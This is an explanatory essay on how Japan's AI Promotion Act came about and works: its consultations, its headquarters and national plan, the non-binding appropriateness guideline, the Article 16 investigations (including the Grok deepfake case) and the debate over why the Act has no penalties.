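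The group's table of risks makes the omission more striking. It lists 14 kinds of risk alongside the existing Japanese laws that apply to them. In the final version, the only risk with no law listed is that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, AI able to perform a wide range of tasks at a human level. JEITA had suggested that any new law concentrate on risks without a law of their own. The table's draft version had also listed no law for harm from people's relationships with chatbots. After a comment from a member of the public, the secretariat added the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures for that risk, though the Act organises public prevention work and does not regulate software.

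### What the public changed

The government took comments on the draft from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 and received 4,557. Of these, 4,217 came from only 1,868 individuals, and 340 came from 38 organisations. The totals do not measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part, but the comments do show which objections the hearings had missed.

Many individuals said that guidelines and existing laws were not enough and asked for penalties. They wanted developers to disclose their training data, and they wanted watermarks or similar measures against deepfakes. Some complained that the group had not heard from the people whose work AI companies use for training. Organisations were more worried about excessive investigations and certification, unclear definitions, and rules that differed from those abroad. But SoftBank asked for Japanese and foreign companies to be regulated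 in the same way, arguing that some foreign companies might weigh the penalties against the profits and operate in grey areas.

In response to the calls for binding rules, the secretariat added examples of what the planned government guideline might cover, such as reducing harmful output, disclosing risks and making training data suitably transparent. It also added three criminal cases to show that existing law applied to the misuse of AI: a faked pornographic video of a celebrity, a computer virus made with generative AI, and a fraud using an AI-generated woman. These cases show that the police can act after a crime, but they do not address the calls for developers to make such crimes harder to commit.

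Other additions were that some countries require labels on AI-generated content and that Trump had revoked the American order. The secretariat told the last meeting, on 4 February 2025, that none of the changes affected the substance, according to the AI Strategy Council and study group's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). One member reminded the others that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights could outweigh innovation in the short term. The members then approved the report without objection.

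## What went into law and what stayed voluntary

The study group recommended a legal basis for a central body with a national plan, a government guideline in line with international norms, and a way to obtain information from companies, especially after serious incidents. It left safety evaluation, certification, and companies' own precautions voluntary.

The Cabinet approved the bill for the AI Promotion Act on 28 February 2025, just over three weeks after the study group adopted its report. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May. Most of the Act took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September. It has 28 articles and no penalties. Most articles give tasks to the state, and One Asia Lawyers Group counts only one, Article 7, that in substance sets rules of conduct for companies.

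### Why the government wanted a new law

In January 2025 the Cabinet Office had to justify the bill to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before they go to the Diet. The office's explanation, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), mainly covers gaps between existing statutes and barely addresses whether companies follow voluntary rules.

Japan already had basic acts on science and innovation and on digital society. Basic acts set principles and leave the details to other laws. Officials argued that the science act covered only research and development, the digital act covered only the use of information, and neither dealt with national security. They said AI needed a law covering everything from basic research to everyday use because these stages now overlap. They modelled the bill on a 2014 law on health and medical strategy, which also covers everything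 from research to practical use.

The officials also argued that anxiety was holding back adoption. In a 2024 opinion poll, about 70% of people who had never used AI felt more anxious than hopeful about its spread, while about 80% of those who had used it felt more hopeful. The officials concluded that the government had to relieve people's worries to get more of them to use AI. That may be right, but the poll results would be much the same if hopeful people were quicker to try AI.

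This reasoning helps explain why the Act is so mild. Its purpose was to promote AI, with safety as a condition of wider use. Justifying penalties would have required evidence that voluntary rules were failing, and the study group had not collected any.

### A headquarters and a national plan

Two ministries cannot direct the rest of the government by issuing a guideline, and the AI Strategy Council could only advise. The Interim Report therefore called for a central body with a clear legal power to ask other ministries for cooperation. The Japanese term for this body means "control tower", but officials translated it as "strategic leadership board" in the AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group's *Overviews of Interim Report*. The January explanation adds that, because statutes had already created councils for science policy and for digital society, a statute was the clearest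 way to establish which body now led on AI.

Articles 19 to 28 set up the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, with every other minister as a member. Article 18 requires the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan, which the headquarters drafts and the Cabinet approves.

In the January version of the bill, the headquarters could ask ministries, local governments and public bodies for documents and explanations. It could also request help from anyone else when especially necessary, but officials had in mind things like interviewing outside experts. None of these powers allowed it to give orders to a company.

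The headquarters had met five times by 10 July 2026. According to One Asia, the headquarters and its expert panel focused their meetings that year on revising the plan and on strategies for AI in particular industries.

### The appropriateness guideline

Providing a guideline was the function that least needed a law, since MIC and METI had issued the AI Business Guidelines without one. Article 13 adds a duty on the state to provide a guideline in keeping with international norms, and a later government could not drop that duty while the article stood. The article also allows for a wider audience than the AI Business Guidelines, which are for businesses. Officials wanted the new guideline to reach everyone involved with AI.

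Article 13 does not oblige anyone outside government to follow the guideline it requires. Officials told the Cabinet Legislation Bureau that a non-binding guideline was enough because existing international norms, such as those of the Hiroshima AI Process, did not necessarily require compulsion. They also cited the AI Business Guidelines as an existing guideline for all sectors and said new documents could count too. The government could plausibly have used the AI Business Guidelines to meet its new duty.

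The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters adopted a separate and much shorter document, the *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), on 19 December. Its ten "main elements" cover the same subjects as the ten principles of the AI Business Guidelines. The headquarters declined to set a single standard of appropriateness and expects each organisation to respond according to its size, its position, the risks and the technology available.

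Companies that develop and provide AI products should pay particular attention to five matters, as should research institutions that supply AI to others:

- manage risks over the whole life of a system, with senior managers involved
- explain, within reason, where training data and outputs come from, and tell users about the system's limits
- guard against criminal misuse and harmful output
- prepare a plan for keeping services going when systems fail
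- keep talking to the owners of data, such as holders of intellectual property

Developers with a large social impact should also look for ways to return benefits to those owners. If someone asks a developer to disclose its training data, the headquarters considers it desirable for the developer to respond as far as possible. Even if the data are a trade secret, it expects the developer to consider the request sincerely and discuss it. An illustrator who suspects a developer trained on her drawings can cite this passage, but it gives her no right to an answer.

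The government held two week-long consultations. It received 352 comments on an outline in November (Cabinet Office, *「指針骨子」に対する意見募集の結果概要*, 2025) and 377 on a draft in December (*「ＡＩ指針（案）」に対する意見募集の結果概要*, 2025). One respondent had asked at the outline stage for passages on the origin of training data and on recognising AI output, and welcomed their addition to the draft. Others wanted the marking of AI output to be compulsory. The headquarters settled the text eight days after the second consultation closed. In it, the headquarters still asks companies to introduce marking technology only "as necessary".

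### Asking companies for information

The study group's reason for wanting a law was strongest here, because the AI Business Guidelines gave officials no legal basis for questioning companies.

Under Article 16 of the Act, the state must collect information on the development and use of AI, analyse cases in which improper use or development has harmed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. Based on the results, it must give guidance, advice or information, or take other necessary measures. Under Article 7, businesses must cooperate with the measures the state takes. "Businesses" covers developers, providers, and companies whose staff only use a chatbot at work.

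Under Article 7, a company need only "strive" to make active use of AI, but it "must" cooperate. In the January draft, research institutions and citizens only had to try to cooperate. Officials said the duty on businesses was stricter because businesses bring AI out of research and into society.

Since the Act, a developer that refuses to tell officials how it tests an image generator breaches a statutory duty, which a compliance department or a large customer may take seriously. Officials can respond with guidance under Article 16, and press reports cited by One Asia suggest that they may consider naming the company in some cases. But the Act does not let them fine the company or seize its documents.

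Committees in both houses of the Diet passed resolutions asking officials to protect trade secrets and avoid imposing heavy burdens. They also asked officials to reuse the reports that AI developers file voluntarily under the Hiroshima AI Process, to spare companies duplicate reporting. Only 24 organisations had filed such a report by December 2025, so officials would have no report to reuse for most companies.

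Foreign companies are harder to regulate. The Interim Report proposed rules that clearly covered them, partly so that Japanese firms would not be at a disadvantage, and suggested contacting them through a Japanese branch or representative. The Act has no express provision on whether it applies abroad. The responsible minister told the House of Representatives on 8 April 2025 that it applied to foreign operators doing business with companies or people in Japan, for example in Japanese, and a note in the appropriateness guideline also includes them. A developer with no office in Japan would still probably lose little by ignoring a letter from the government.

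### From an incident to published findings

The study group also set out what officials should do after a serious incident. Such an incident might occur if an AI hiring tool used by several employers began to reject women far more often than equally qualified men.

The Act does not require companies to report incidents, so officials might learn of one from a complaint, a journalist, a survey or a company that comes forward. The study group wanted the government to step in when serious harm had occurred or was highly likely. Article 16 mentions only cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed, although its general reference to other research could cover a near miss.

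Next, officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to investigate. The study group set no threshold and expected officials to judge from the cases and knowledge they had built up, which leaves them little basis for deciding in the early years.

Officials then look for the cause. They may need answers from the employers, the provider and the developer, who all have a duty to cooperate. The developer may have trained the model on biased records, or the provider may have introduced the bias by retraining it later.

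Once they know the cause, officials can advise the provider to correct the model and the employers to review their rejections, but neither has to follow the advice. If the facts point to a breach of employment or data protection law, the authority responsible for that law can use its own powers.

Finally, the government publishes its findings, leaving out trade secrets where necessary, so that other employers can check their own tools. The purpose is to stop the harm from spreading or happening again. A rejected applicant who wants compensation still has to rely on existing law.

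### How the layers fit together

| Layer | Whom it addresses | What it contains | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act | Mainly the state; businesses under Article 7 | Headquarters, national plan, guideline, investigations | Guidance and possibly publicity, but no penalty |
| Appropriateness guideline | Government, research institutions, businesses and citizens | General aims and a few priorities for each group | No direct consequence |
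| AI Business Guidelines | Everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business | Detailed advice for each role | No direct consequence |
| Other laws, such as those on cars, medical devices and personal data | Whomever each law covers | Binding duties | The penalties, orders or damages that the law provides |

The AI Business Guidelines still have no legal force. The headquarters says its own guideline aims to encourage voluntary efforts, and it would be odd if the more detailed document below it were stricter. This weighs against the argument that Article 7 makes the AI Business Guidelines compulsory indirectly by requiring businesses to cooperate with state measures, which arguably include guidelines.

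The AI Business Guidelines have changed more in rank than in force. In 2024 they were Japan's main statement of what businesses should do about AI. They now rank below the appropriateness guideline, which the prime minister and all the other ministers decided, and the headquarters requires ministries to revise other domestic guidelines to fit that guideline's intent. The appropriateness guideline also tells businesses to use such guidelines, though it doesn't mention the AI Business Guidelines by name. The two documents cover the same ten subjects, so serious conflicts are unlikely. One Asia advises companies to take their general direction from the Act and the appropriateness guideline and to build their internal systems from the AI Business Guidelines.

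Binding rules still come from other laws, as the study group intended. In April 2026 METI published a guide to how existing civil liability law applies when AI causes harm. It distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that people rely on in place of their own judgement.

A bill to amend the data protection act may also introduce financial sanctions. The bill, still pending when officials drafted the second AI Basic Plan in July 2026, would let companies share personal data without consent for certain kinds of AI development. Companies that broke the conditions could have to pay a surcharge.

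### What officials have investigated

The government began its first inquiries under Article 16 before the headquarters existed. It reported the results in September 2025 in *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について*, a set of slides on AI that makes sexual deepfakes and AI in hiring and staff appraisal.

Officials found that apps had made sexual deepfakes easy to produce and that a non-profit organisation was recording more victims. They expected the problem to grow and promised to consider countermeasures with the ministries concerned. They also found that suppliers in Japan already offered AI for job interviews, pay assessment and staff placement. Only some companies used these functions, but officials expected more to do so.

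The headline findings on employment cover how common the tools are, but not whether recruiters explain AI decisions to applicants, a question that had worried a study group member. Officials planned further work on how companies use AI, on developers' safety measures and on violations of people's rights, according to *今後の検討事項について* (2025), a one-page programme from the same month.

In January 2026 the government confronted X Corp because Grok, the AI service on Elon Musk's platform X, had caused an international scandal over sexualised images. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said Japan had asked the company for immediate improvements and received no reply, according to The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X’s AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Kwaak (2026), in *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action*,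 called the government's response Japan's sternest warning yet and reported a threat of "all possible measures".

The Grok case fits Article 16 well, and the September survey had dealt with the same kind of harm. But a minister can ask a company to change its product without relying on any statute, so the request does not prove that the government was using the Act. The case is therefore only a probable use of the investigative power, whereas the surveys are clear ones.

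X had not responded by 16 January, which suggests that a duty to cooperate does not work well, though a company may answer late. Even if X had made changes promptly, it would have been hard to credit Japan, because regulators in several other countries had already taken action over Grok.

### The case against a law without penalties

One criticism of the Act is that companies that ignored the Guidelines can ignore it too. Respondents to the November 2025 consultation argued that AI-generated falsehoods were already causing harm and called for rules with penalties. Some wanted the government to act, by law if necessary, before relying on people to use AI responsibly. Officials replied only that they would refer to the comments when preparing the guideline and considering future policy.

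The government's reasoning rests on the study group's view that a legal duty influences companies even without a penalty. In the Interim Report, the group also expected publicity to help, because customers can choose safer models if the government collects and publishes information on the safety of widely used ones.

This is plausible for a well-known company that sells to banks or ministries, because those customers would notice an official warning. It is much less plausible for the makers of an app that undresses people in photographs, because their customers want what officials would warn against, and naming the app might advertise it.

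One Asia gives a different reason to take the Act seriously, which is that it may become stricter. A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The Diet committees' resolutions went further, asking the government to consider regulation graded by risk if new risks appear that existing laws and guidelines cannot easily handle.

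### The second plan

The Cabinet adopted the second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first. The draft prepared for the headquarters, *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), describes the spread of AI agents as the main change since the first plan. Officials worried about agents that find and exploit software flaws by themselves, failures that spread from one system to another, and confusion over who is responsible when an agent causes harm.

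The government promised to use Article 16 more flexibly and to review the Act and related rules "actively and constantly". The headquarters is to gather information on technology, incidents and test results, and to prompt ministries to check their laws and guidelines against it. For now, the government will also revise the plan every year.

Two other measures in the draft could make investigations work better. Officials want to strengthen the AI Safety Institute and use its test results in the rules, which would make officials less dependent on what developers choose to tell them. They also want more public advice centres for people harmed by AI, and proper complaints systems at companies. Because the Act doesn't require anyone to report incidents, complaints may be the best way for officials to learn of them.

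One Asia regards the present Act as a first step toward tighter regulation. It could be, but the promised constant review could just as well remove duties as add them. Elsewhere in the draft, officials propose a fundamental review of AI laws and guidelines to speed up adoption. The officials set no date or test for introducing penalties. The closest thing to a test is the Diet committees' condition that existing laws and guidelines cannot easily handle a new risk, and the government decides when that condition is met.
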